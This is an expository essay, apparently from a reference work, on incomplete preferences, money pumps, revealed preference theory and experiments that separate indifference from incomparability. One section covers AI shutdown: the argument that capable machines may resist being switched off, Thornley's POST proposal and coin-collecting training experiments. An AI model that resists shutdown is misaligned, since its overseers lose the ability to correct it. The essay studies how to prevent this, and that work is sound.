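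- The second result still holds when chance events intervene, provided that their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that reasons backwards doesn't need this proviso.

These results prove that an agent can keep its gaps and avoid dominated sequences, which end with something strictly worse than another available sequence would have given. They don't prove that rationality requires the rule, or that real agents will follow it. Petersen also shows that reasoning backwards is not enough without the clause about earlier options. So he and Gustafsson agree that an agent with gaps needs to take account of what it has given up, but they disagree about whether it is allowed to.

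Gustafsson regards L+ as a sunk cost once it has gone and asks why it should affect the choice between C and L. But people who honour sunk costs usually go wrong by acting against their present preferences, as when they sit through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. Our chooser's preferences don't settle whether she should take C or L, so she can decide based on her past choices without acting against those preferences. The premise that past choices never matter therefore seems too strong for agents with incomplete preferences.

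### Behaving as if preferences were complete

Once our chooser has given up L+ for C, the rule makes her refuse L, just as if she preferred C to L. Each refusal might settle how she chooses between another pair of options, until she behaved exactly like someone with complete preferences.

Petersen and Eric Chen answer that this confuses what her preferences allow with what she happens to do. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show it ranked hay above water. If our chooser faced the first offer again, she might keep L+.

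In a published exchange with Petersen, the AI researcher John Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the start, when the agent picks its plan. A designer who wants a machine to leave its off switch alone cares about what it does, and gains little from knowing that it might have picked another plan. Petersen replied that having several acceptable plans matters because the agent then doesn't mind which of them it gets, and that Thornley's proposal has further conditions that determine what the agent does. The reply shows that the agent's preferences stay incomplete, but whether the agent behaves as the designer wants depends on those further conditions.

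Offers that the agent didn't foresee raise a harder problem. Suppose our chooser takes C over L+, believing the choice to be final, and someone then offers her L. To avoid ending with something worse than she turned down, she must refuse, although she never ranked L against C. Petersen proves a limit on how much earlier choices can constrain later ones in this way. Suppose the options divide into n classes, and the agent ranks everything within a class and nothing across classes. However many offers arrive, the agent's choice always stays open among at least n options. For example, if law careers form one class and music careers the other, the choice between the best law career and the best music career is never settled.

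This limit depends on comparability being transitive, which it isn't once we include managing an orchestra (M). Our chooser ranks C+ above both M and C, but she doesn't rank M against C. Her options therefore can't be divided into classes, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

### Gaining by completing preferences

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to get rid of them, though Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. In their example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to exchange it for another, which they accept only if both prefer the new one.

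| | Best | Second | Third | Fourth | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | sausage | anchovy | pepperoni | mushroom | cheese |
| John | sausage | pepperoni | mushroom | anchovy | cheese |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they don't rank anchovy against either topping. John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gave up his veto, they could sometimes get from mushroom to pepperoni through anchovy. As a pair, they would then have a complete ranking, with sausage first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

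This might leave David worse off if chances to exchange anchovy for pepperoni are much more common. So they make the contract random: each gives up his veto with some probability, and they choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom, and both prefer pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell extend this to any agent that prefers one option to another and ranks neither against a third, as our chooser does with L+, L and C. They conclude that such preferences are unstable, because the agent would do better by committing itself to more complete ones.

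Petersen answers that the argument depends on John and David accepting an exchange only if it is an immediate improvement for both. An agent that looks ahead can take anchovy without preferring it to mushroom, because it expects to exchange the anchovy for pepperoni. It then gets the benefit the contract was supposed to bring without needing the contract. An agent that can't look ahead won't see that benefit, so it has no reason to sign.

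Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their agents are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they make the contract. They say this can happen when a designer, evolution or a training process shapes a short-sighted agent in advance. They add that people who expect different offers might disagree on the probabilities.

The designer's case is the most plausible, but the benefit depends on what the designer knows. Suppose an agent without foresight chooses L with probability p and otherwise C. In the first case, which occurs half the time, L+ later becomes available only if the agent chose C. In the second, C+ becomes available only if it chose L. The agent misses a better version of the career it chose with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is, so making it always choose C or always choose L doesn't reduce the risk. A designer who knows that the first case instead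 has a probability of 0.6 can reduce the risk to 0.4 by making the agent always choose C. But this also changes how often the agent ends up in law or music, which may not be an improvement according to its preferences.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Many writers on AI have used money pumps to predict what very capable machines will be like. They argue that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated sequences. They conclude that capable machines, which will avoid such sequences, will each come to maximise a single utility function. Some writers add that such machines are likely to seek power and resist being switched off.

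The theorems they cite don't establish the first step. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker all include completeness among their axioms and don't concern losses or exploitation. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't require the agent to rank every pair of outcomes. The complete class theorem comes closest to establishing the step. It shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

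Some defenders reply that any short statement of a theorem leaves out assumptions. They can also prove theorems about money pumps. For example, if an agent can say how much it would pay to move from any possible world to any other, and no series of moves can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. But an agent that can put a price on every exchange already has complete preferences, so the theorem can't be a reason for completeness.

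The case for completeness therefore rests on arguments like Gustafsson's, whose premises are open to dispute. Even if he is right that gaps are irrational, a machine might still have them. To predict that it won't, we would need evidence that training removes gaps. Wentworth and Lorell's argument about a far-sighted designer gives only a possible mechanism for removing them.

### Gaps by design

Other writers think incomplete preferences are useful for safety. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the data used to align AI systems with human values usually come from people who had to state a preference between two alternatives, even if they couldn't compare them, which can make a fully rational person look less than rational. The paper also argues that one of its safety results extends to people with competing utilities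 only if we drop completeness.

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training artificial agents to have incomplete preferences. They would have preferences only between histories of the same length, a condition he calls POST. An agent that prefers longer histories has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and one that prefers shorter histories has a reason to get itself switched off.

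Indifference would not be enough, because if a coin-collecting robot were indifferent between a short history with one coin and a long history with one coin, then by transitivity it would prefer a long history with two coins to the short one. It would then have a reason to avoid being switched off. If it has a gap instead, the extra coin does not create a preference. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how probable the different lengths are.

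Such a robot could face a money pump. It might trade a long history with two coins for a short history, and then trade the short history for a long one with only one coin. If it avoided this by completing its preferences, it would again rank long histories against short ones, and could have a reason to resist being switched off. That is why Wentworth and Lorell regarded their argument as bad news for the proposal, and why rules that avoid the loss without completing the preferences matter to it.

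Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents to behave in this way. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes their experiments on small grids, where an agent moves about collecting coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. They scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is

−[P(l₁) log₂ P(l₁) + P(l₂) log₂ P(l₂) + …],

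where P(l) is the probability that the game has length l. With two possible lengths, it is 1 if they are equally likely and about 0.47 if one has a probability of 90%. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects at each length with the most it could expect to collect in that time, and averages the results. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. A perfectly neutral agent that plays both lengths well collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always presses the button gets 100. Both have a usefulness score of 1, because the measure never compares one length with the other. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

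The people who want the coins do lose out, but this isn't a money pump, because the agent doesn't prefer the long game to the short one. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends partly on how likely capable agents are to resist being switched off. Thorstad argues that neither existing experiments nor formal results show that agents would resist shutdown when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

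## Inferring preferences from choices

The researchers who trained agents to collect coins measured the agents' neutrality by recording which games they played. Economists have tried to infer people's preferences in much the same way since 1938, when Paul Samuelson proposed to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis". Most economists thought that nobody could measure utility, so Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of consumer demand from conditions on observable choices alone. As Beck recounts, he managed only part of this. Hendrik Houthakker supplied the rest in 1950, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that the approach Samuelson had meant to eliminate utility could be used to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

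Economists call the preferences that they attribute to people on this evidence revealed preferences.

### Choices from menus

Suppose we know, for every menu, which options our chooser is willing to take. We can say that she accepts those options. She may accept several, but she accepts at least one from every menu. Sen named two conditions on such choices:

- Alpha: if she accepts x from a menu, she accepts x from every smaller menu that contains it.
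- Beta: if she accepts both x and y from a menu, then from any larger menu that contains everything on it she accepts both or neither.

Sen's conditions alpha and beta are together equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference. The axiom requires that if an agent accepts x from one menu and y from another, and both menus contain both options, then she also accepts x from the second menu. It follows from Sen's conditions because alpha implies that she accepts both x and y when they are the only options, and beta then implies that she accepts x from the second menu, since she accepts y from it.

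These conditions amount to maximising a complete preorder. We can count x as at least as good as y if she accepts x from the menu of just x and y. This relation is complete because she accepts something from every pair. To check that it is transitive, suppose that x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. If she accepts z from the menu of all three, then by alpha she accepts z from the pair y and z. She accepts y from that pair too, so by beta she accepts y from all three. If she accepts y from all three, the same reasoning shows that she accepts x. So she accepts x from all three in any case. By alpha she then accepts x from the pair x and z, which makes x at least as good as z.

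The relation also predicts her choices from larger menus, where she accepts exactly the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu. By alpha, anything she accepts meets this condition. Now suppose x is at least as good as everything on a menu from which she accepts y. She accepts x from the pair x and y, and by alpha she accepts y from that pair too, so by beta she accepts x from the whole menu. Conversely, anyone who maximises a complete preorder satisfies both alpha and beta.

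Schenone (2023), in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, points out that the weak axiom ensures both that the ranking of pairs is transitive and that this ranking explains choices from larger menus. Either property can fail while the other holds. One of Schenone's shoppers takes apples over dates when those are the only fruits, but accepts either when bananas and kiwis are also available. This violates alpha, although the shopper's choices from pairs are transitive. Sen's guest, who avoids the largest slice of cake, is a similar case.

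The opposite failure occurs under maximality if our chooser doesn't rank L or L+ against C. She accepts both L and C from a menu of those two, but only C and L+ once L+ is added, so beta fails even though alpha holds. The ranking of pairs now predicts her choice from all three careers, but it isn't transitive, because C is level with both L and L+ while L+ ranks above L.

### Choices from budgets

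No one can observe a person's choices from every menu, but economists often know what people bought and at what prices. A purchase is a choice from everything the buyer could afford, so it reveals that she considers the bundle she bought at least as good as any that cost no more. If another bundle cost less, and she always wants more of something, then she strictly prefers the one she bought, because she could have bought the cheaper bundle and spent the leftover money on more of what she wants.

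The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids cycles of revealed preferences that include a strict one. The weak axiom, applied to budgets, forbids only cycles of two bundles. With two goods, the two axioms rule out the same purchases, but with three or more goods, someone's purchases can satisfy the weak axiom and still form a cycle of three or more bundles.

Here is a violation of both. A shopper buys bread and cheese on two occasions, and (2, 4) means two loaves and four cheeses.

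| Price of bread and of cheese | Cost of (2, 4) | Cost of (4, 2) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 8 | (2, 4) |
| 2 and 1 | 8 | 10 | (4, 2) |

Each time, she buys more of whichever good is more expensive, paying 10 when the other bundle would have cost 8. Her purchases therefore reveal a strict preference for each bundle over the other.

Afriat's theorem connects the generalised axiom with utility. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, state it as the equivalence of three conditions on a finite list of purchases:

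- Some continuous, concave utility function that increases with the quantity of each good makes every purchase the best that the buyer could afford.
- There are numbers Uᵢ and positive numbers λᵢ, one of each for every purchase, such that Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ(pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ) for all i and j. Here pⱼ·xᵢ is the cost of bundle i at the prices of purchase j.
- The purchases satisfy the generalised axiom.

We can think of Uᵢ as the utility of bundle i and of λⱼ as the value of an extra unit of money at purchase j. The shopper's two purchases would require U₂ ≤ U₁ − 2λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 2λ₂, so each bundle would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible.

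When suitable numbers exist, they give us a utility function. For any bundle x, let u(x) be the smallest value of Uⱼ + λⱼ(pⱼ·x − pⱼ·xⱼ) over all purchases j. The inequalities guarantee that u(xⱼ) = Uⱼ for each bundle xⱼ that the buyer bought. Any other bundle she could have afforded when she bought xⱼ cost no more than xⱼ, so its utility is at most Uⱼ. A computer can look for the numbers Uⱼ and λⱼ by linear programming.

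Many other functions would fit the same purchases, so the theorem gives preferences she might have but doesn't show that she has them. This kind of data also can't reveal some features of preferences. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, discuss the assumption that someone who finds two bundles equally good will like a mixture at least as much as either. When each good has a fixed price per unit, any purchases that fit a utility function also fit one with this property, so they can't show that a buyer dislikes mixtures. Other pricing schemes can make the assumption testable.

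### How inconsistent, and how hard is the test?

Almost everyone who makes enough choices violates the generalised axiom somewhere, so economists need to measure how badly. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest number e between 0 and 1 at which no violation remains when every budget is shrunk to e times what the buyer spent. With budgets shrunk this way, a purchase is evidence that the buyer likes it at least as much as another bundle only if that bundle cost no more than the shrunken budget, and evidence of a strict preference only if it cost less.

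For our shopper, the violation remains at e = 0.9, because 8 is less than 9. At e = 0.8, each bundle is revealed only to be at least as good as the other, so they can be tied. Her index is therefore 0.8. This means some utility function makes each of her purchases at least as good as anything that cost at most 80% as much. Her inconsistency may have wasted up to a fifth of her budget, or she may be unable to tell similar bundles apart. The index doesn't show which purchase was the mistake, if either was.

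*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also describes three alternatives to Afriat's index, which give quite different figures for the same two purchases.

| Index | What it measures | Our shopper |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | the share of each budget at which violations disappear | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks | the largest share of purchases that are consistent with each other | 0.5 |
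| Money pump | what a trader could extract, as a share of spending | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost | the cost of the comparisons we must discard, as a share of spending | 0.1 |

The trader in the third row buys each bundle at the prices where it costs 8 and sells it to her at the prices where it costs 10, making a profit of 4 on the 20 she spends.

A high score means little if almost any behaviour would produce one. Someone who picked a random point on each of our shopper's budget lines would satisfy the axiom eight times in nine. More goods make the test easier to pass. In Crawford and Tian's illustration with two budgets, about 82% of possible choices satisfy the axiom with two goods and about 95% with three. They prove that with a fixed number of purchases, and prices that continue to vary, the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as goods are added. A cycle requires at least one bundle concentrated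 on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. With many goods, most ways of dividing a budget spread the money too evenly for that.

### A test with three securities

A good test therefore needs few goods and many budgets. *Ever since Ellsberg* analyses data from an experiment of this kind, which David Ahn and co-authors published in 2014. Each of 154 subjects divided a budget among three securities in 50 rounds, with new prices each round. Each security paid one token if its state occurred and nothing otherwise. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was split between the other two. At the end, the experimenters paid them for one round chosen at random.

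Only 20 subjects (13%) made choices that some utility function could explain perfectly. One subject's choices met a stricter standard, which required the function to respect the known probabilities and treat the two uncertain states alike. No subject's choices fitted expected utility perfectly with equal probabilities for the three states, and other probabilities did not improve the fit much.

Most departures from utility maximisation were small. The median subject wasted at most 3.6% of the budget by Afriat's measure, and nine in ten wasted no more than about 14%. Expected utility fit the choices less well, and only 28.6% of subjects scored above 0.9 for consistency with it. One subject bought nearly equal amounts of the two securities with unknown odds, which avoids exposure to those odds. This subject scored 0.94 for consistency with some utility function but only 0.66 for expected utility.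 These choices were hardly random, but averaging across subjects would have hidden the pattern.

In a companion experiment, 168 subjects faced the same kind of problem but knew that all three states were equally likely. Their median waste was 3.2%, and neither their consistency scores nor their scores for expected utility differed significantly from those of the first group. Not knowing the odds did change how people departed from expected utility. For 80 of the 154 subjects in the first group, theories that allow for attitudes to unknown odds, like those inspired by Ellsberg's urn, could account for more than half of the departure. When the odds were known, alternatives to expected utility could account for much less.

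*Ever since Ellsberg* draws the bolder conclusion that the violations appear to reflect incomplete preferences. Every subject who violated the generalised axiom also violated the weak one, and someone who perfectly maximises a complete preference over budgets can't violate the weak axiom. But a subject with complete preferences who sometimes misjudged a point on a three-dimensional graph would violate it too. The experiment therefore shows that few people maximise a complete preference without error, but not whether this is because their preferences are incomplete or because they make mistakes in maximising them.

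Consistency in an experiment may also be a poor predictor of consistency elsewhere. Chen and colleagues measured how consistent 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain were in their purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months, and in 22 choices between risky investments. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on all four indices. In a further experiment with 302 customers, scores on tasks about risk, food and sharing money were moderately correlated. So a low score in one setting is weak evidence that someone is bad at making decisions in general. A household's tastes can also change in two years, and that change would count as inconsistency in its score.

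### Beliefs and forced choices

Even consistent choices can mislead an observer who doesn't know what the agent believes. Our applicant preferred music to law but applied to law school because she thought she had only a 30% chance of a career as a clarinettist. An observer might conclude that she would rather be a lawyer. If a teacher persuaded her that the chance was 50%, with a 30% chance of teaching and a 20% chance of debt, the conservatoire would have an expected utility of 0.62 for her, compared with 0.56 for law school. She would then choose the conservatoire, although her preferences between the outcomes hadn't changed.

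Hausman has long made this objection to identifying preferences with choices. He adds that people need preferences between things they will never choose between. For example, a player choosing an opening move has to rank outcomes that only her opponent's reply can decide between. Savage's method infers both beliefs and preferences from choices, but it can get the beliefs wrong when prizes are worth less in some states than in others, as careers were in the recession example.

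Requiring an agent to choose something can also hide gaps in her preferences. In the proof about menus, the revealed relation was complete only because she had to accept at least one option from every pair. If an observer sees only the option she takes, her choices can form a cycle even when her strict preferences don't, as in Mandler's argument. In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok weakened the weak axiom to allow for pairs she doesn't rank, which lets an observer describe her more accurately.

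### Goals and errors

An observer who sees a strange choice may attribute it to a strange goal or to a mistake. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that the observer can't tell which from behaviour alone. They were interested in machines that might learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

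They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. Only the behaviour is visible. Suppose our chooser always takes law. At least three accounts of her fit perfectly:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| law | she takes what she wants most |
| anything except law | she takes what she wants least |
| nothing in particular | she takes law whatever she wants |

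We can construct these three accounts for any behaviour. They predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no observation can distinguish between them. The first is the utility function from Shah's argument, which rewards an agent for whatever it does.

Simplicity gives us no reason to prefer a realistic account, which would separate a person's goals from her biases, over these three. Any account has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and each of the three adds only a short instruction to a description of that behaviour. So none of them can be much more complex than the simplest possible account, and a realistic account would probably be longer than they are.

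The result doesn't rule out inferring preferences from choices combined with assumptions about how people go wrong. Afriat's method already relies on the assumption that more is better, since otherwise indifference to everything would explain any purchases. The efficiency index also relies on the assumption that the buyer is trying to get what she wants and falls short. These assumptions are sensible for someone buying cheese, but they don't come from her purchases. Asking her about her goals doesn't remove the need for assumptions, because her answers are behaviour too, and we have to assume that she usually means what she says.

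Economists who want to improve people's lives often treat departures from the axioms as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects that this approach imagines a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The objection seems right when the only evidence for the inner agent's preferences is that they would satisfy the axioms. If a buyer misreads a label and wants her money back when she notices, there is better reason to call her purchase a mistake.

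### Defending the use of choices

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer gave the best-known defence of relying on choices in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), arguing from the division of labour between disciplines. According to the economics blog Noahpinion (2015), they allow psychology and neuroscience to suggest new economic models, but object to using findings from those fields to support or reject the models, or to set new standards of welfare such as happiness. They argue that economic data consist of choices, and that a person's aversion to risk, for instance, "can only be revealed through choice behavior".

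Gul and Pesendorfer's rule is reasonable for testing predictions about choices. If a model predicts how people will respond to a change in prices, the relevant evidence is how they respond. But when several models fit the old choices, other evidence can help a modeller decide which will still hold in new conditions. For example, someone who has asked our applicant what she thinks her chances are can easily predict how she will behave after talking to her teacher. The rule is also least useful where choices are rare, as with careers.

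Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) defends a more moderate position. Thoma accepts that economists must refer to an agent's beliefs when they describe her options, but argues that they can still treat her preferences as patterns in her choices. As Beck explains, Thoma requires a description of the options to fit what the agent believes about them and to include any feature the agent perceives whose presence or absence would change her choice.

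Suppose someone normally drinks coffee but takes tea before an important meeting, to stay calm. By the second condition, her options must include "tea before a meeting" and "coffee on a quiet day". Beck objects that the features that would change her choice are the ones her preferences respond to. Thoma would then be relying on information about preferences without calling it that. The objection is partly fair, but an experimenter could find those features by changing what the drinker believes and watching what she does, without a theory of why they matter to her.

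Thoma also uses the example of the drinker to argue against the view that preferences are judgements. On a quiet day, the drinker takes coffee because she likes the taste, and she probably never forms the thought that she prefers coffee without a meeting to tea without one. If preferences had to be conscious attitudes as detailed as the theory's options, few people would have them. Treating preferences as patterns in choice avoids this problem. It also lets economists apply the same theory to agents who reach their decisions in very different ways.

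Beck replies that preferences can be mental states without being conscious. They might be whatever internal mechanism produces the whole pattern of choices, and economists could leave its details to psychologists. In his example, we observe the drinker only on quiet days. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would summarise those choices perfectly but misdescribe the mechanism, which responds to meetings. Thoma can answer that the pattern includes what the drinker would choose on days we haven't observed. That defends the definition, but we still can't tell from records of quiet days what she would drink before a meeting.

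## Telling incomparability from indifference in experiments

Suppose we offer our chooser L or C and she takes C. She may prefer C, be indifferent between them or have a gap in her preferences. Repeating the offer can help us rule out a preference, since someone with no preference might take L next time. But it can't distinguish indifference from a gap, because in both cases she may take either career.

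### What third options reveal

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok 2006) argues that an observer can tell indifference from incomparability by looking at choices that include other options. *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice* (Ok and Tserenjigmid 2022) explains the test. Suppose an agent strictly prefers neither x nor y to the other. She is indifferent if every third option that is better than one is also better than the other, and every third option that is worse than one is also worse than the other. Otherwise she has a gap. This is the small-improvement test applied to choices, with L+ as the third option.

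| Menu | What she accepts if L and C are tied | What she accepts if she ranks C against neither law career |
|---|---|---|
| L, C | L or C | L or C |
| L, L+ | L+ | L+ |
| C, L+ | L+ | C or L+ |
| L, C, L+ | L+ | C or L+ |

The right-hand column violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, because adding L+ makes her stop accepting L but not C. Under Eliaz and Ok's weaker axiom, she must accept x from a menu if, for every y she accepts from that menu, she has accepted x from some menu that contained y. L fails this condition because she accepts L+ and never accepts L when L+ is available. The weaker axiom therefore doesn't require her to accept L, and her choices satisfy it. In general, an agent who follows the rule of maximality satisfies this axiom whether or not her preferences have gaps.

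The result depends on which third options we include. If L and C were the only careers, nothing could distinguish them and we would have to count them as tied. Adding options can turn an apparent tie into a gap, but it can never do the reverse. An experimenter looking for gaps therefore has to include slightly improved versions of the options.

We also rarely see everything a person would accept, because she usually takes only one option from each menu. Ok and Tserenjigmid deal with this by observing repeated choices and counting an option as acceptable if she ever takes it. Suppose she takes C half the time when the alternative is L, and half the time when it is L+, but always takes L+ over L. No complete and transitive ranking allows this if she randomises only between options that are tied. But the method counts rare choices the same as common ones, so someone who takes x over y 99 times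 in 100 counts as willing to take either, although the one choice of y was probably a slip. If she slips now and then on every menu, the method can't distinguish her from someone who is indifferent between all the options.

### Giving people another way to respond

Most experimenters have instead let people do something other than pick one option. Each method assumes that someone with a gap in their preferences will behave in a certain way, but people without such a gap might behave the same way.

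| What subjects may do | Someone with a tie | Someone with a gap | Who else might respond as if they had a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay a little to defer | takes either option | defers | someone who expects to learn more or wants to keep her options open |
| select several options or defer | selects both | defers | someone who would rather not decide now |
| skip a comparison | reports a tie | skips it | someone who doesn't want to think about it |
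| randomise as one option improves | randomises at one point at most | randomises over a range | someone who is hedging |

### Paying to defer

In a 2006 experiment, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer asked subjects to commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of cash, or keep both available and decide a week later. Those who committed got slightly larger prizes. Someone who preferred one option should have committed to it and taken the bonus, and someone who was indifferent should have committed to either. Danan and Ziegelmeyer therefore interpreted giving up the bonus as a sign of incomplete preferences. But a person with complete preferences might also give it up if she expected her tastes or circumstances to change during the week.

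*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) used a shorter delay. Students saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu. The other could defer, which cost £1 in one experiment and 50p in another. At the end of the session, each student made a final choice from a randomly drawn menu, and one student in four received the headset.

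About a third of the subjects who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on almost half the menus. One of them chose one headset over two others, and a different headset over the same two, but deferred when the two favourites appeared together, as Gerasimou's rule for deferral predicts. The rule described 81% of the deferring subjects better than utility maximisation did, but utility maximisation is easy to improve on here, because someone who maximises utility never defers. The rule described only 30% of these subjects perfectly.

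Costa-Gomes and colleagues also tested whether people choose more consistently when they can defer. Of those who could defer, 71% made choices that contained no cycles, compared with 57% of those who couldn't. But someone who skips the hard menus has fewer opportunities to contradict herself. When they subtracted the share of people who would have been consistent if they had chosen at random from the same menus, the figures were 61% and 57%, so most of the difference disappeared. A further experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference between the groups.

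The subjects' answers to a personality questionnaire fit better with some of them having gaps in their preferences. Among the most indecisive third, 47% of those who had to choose were consistent, compared with 78% of those who could defer. Among the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%.

Some subjects might have deferred to get information, because in the first experiment they could try the headsets before making their final choice. In the second experiment subjects couldn't, and they deferred about as often, so this was probably not the main reason. The group that had to choose showed some evidence of learning. Their odds of making an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, although they received no new information. They may have been working out what they wanted as they went. Deferrals didn't become rarer over the session.

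In the first experiment, 58 subjects paid to defer even when the menu contained only one headset. They had nothing to compare it with, so they must have had a reason other than incomparability, such as misunderstanding the task or disliking having to commit. Costa-Gomes and colleagues removed them from the analysis, which left 86 people in the group that could defer, and report that the main results hold with or without them. But the second experiment had no menus with a single headset, so the researchers couldn't identify such people, and some of the deferrals may have had nothing to do with gaps in preferences.

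### Selecting several options

A subject who can take only one headset or none cannot show that she considers two of them equally good. Gerasimou therefore ran an experiment in which subjects could select as many options from each menu as they liked. One group had to select something, while the other could also avoid or delay the choice at a small expected cost. Each subject made 50 decisions.

Utility maximisation best explained about 33% of subjects, and one of two models of incomplete preferences best explained about 22%. None of the three models explained the remaining 45% well. Subjects' preferences usually included indifference between some options, and incomplete preferences often did too, which is evidence that people treat indifference and incomparability differently.

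Bouacida, who also tried to identify every option that subjects would choose from a menu, found many ties but no support for gaps. Complete and transitive preferences could explain 40% of the observed choices, and allowing for gaps didn't explain any more. Complete preferences could explain 96% if the menu was also allowed to influence what people chose, but that model is so flexible that the 96% isn't strong evidence for it. The result for gaps is a problem for the view that they are the usual cause of inconsistent choices, because a model with gaps should then explain many choices that the standard model can't.

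### Asking people whether they can rank two gambles

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people directly whether they preferred one of two gambles, were indifferent or didn't know. The gambles depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on some future date. One, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. The experimenters used the stated rankings to estimate each person's preferences, used that estimate to choose for her in a question she had never seen, and paid her according to that choice. Someone who couldn't rank two gambles therefore had a reason to say so, because a guess might distort the estimate.

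In the main sample, which used simple gambles, 39% of subjects reported at least one gap, but gaps made up only about 3% of all comparisons. Even the subjects who reported gaps did so in only about 7% of their comparisons. With more complex and ambiguous gambles, 76% of subjects reported at least one gap.

The same subjects also made the comparisons when they could not report a tie or a gap. Their choices then violated transitivity much more often, and the ties and gaps they had reported could account for about a third of these violations. Ninety-five percent of subjects chose at least once against a strict preference they had stated in the other part of the experiment, which Nielsen and Rigotti count as indirect evidence of a gap. Direct or indirect evidence of a gap appeared in 98% of subjects.

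The 98% isn't a reliable estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences, because a single reversal is enough to count and careless people make reversals too. Someone with a 5% chance of slipping on each comparison has about a 95% chance of slipping at least once in sixty. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that reversals were most common on the questions that other subjects said they couldn't answer, which suggests that difficulty contributed to them. But people with complete preferences would also make more mistakes on difficult questions.

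Among subjects who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% reported a gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. In another version of the experiment, Nielsen and Rigotti told subjects the exact probability, and the same share reported gaps. Most of these gaps therefore seem to come from unsettled tastes about how much risk to take, and better information about the odds would not have closed them.

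### Randomising and hedging

In 2019 Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl published an experiment in which subjects chose between a bet with unknown odds and each of a series of lotteries with known odds, or left the choice to a randomising device. An indifferent person might randomise once, but should choose the lottery when it is even slightly better. Half the subjects randomised more than once.

Some theories of complete preferences can also explain this. People who dislike unknown odds may randomise to avoid them. For example, if you toss a coin to decide whether to bet on or against an event, you have a 50% chance of winning however likely the event is. Preferences are convex if, whenever two options are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of the two. Someone with convex preferences may strictly prefer a mixture to either of its parts.

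Cettolin and Riedl tried to identify such people in a follow-up experiment that charged for randomisation. According to Costa-Gomes and colleagues, half of those who repeatedly randomised always refused to pay a small amount for it, and about a third were always willing to. The ones who refused behaved as Bewley's model of imprecise beliefs predicts, while the others seem to have wanted randomisation for its own sake. But someone who refused might still have liked hedging, just not enough to pay the fee.

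### Bets on two shapes

In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) tested for hedging without charging subjects to hedge. Their 218 subjects, all students in Toronto, looked at two shapes in each of 12 rounds and could win 30 Canadian dollars by betting on the larger one. They answered three questions per round. In two of them, they compared a bet on one of the shapes with lotteries whose chance of winning rose from 0 to 100%, and answered with a single percentage or a range. For lotteries below the range they got the bet, for lotteries above it they got the lottery, and within the range they got one or the other with equal chances. In the third question, they could bet on either shape or randomise between the two bets.

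Suppose a subject answers "45% to 55%" for both bets. When the lottery has a 55% chance of winning, she takes an even mixture of the left-hand bet and the lottery, although she could have had the lottery itself. If her preferences are complete, the mixture must be at least as good to her as the lottery. The same is true of the mixture with the right-hand bet. If her preferences are also convex, an even mixture of these two mixtures must be at least as good as the lottery too. But this combination contains the two bets in equal parts, and exactly one of them will win, so its chance of winning is

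½ × 50% + ½ × 55% = 52.5%.

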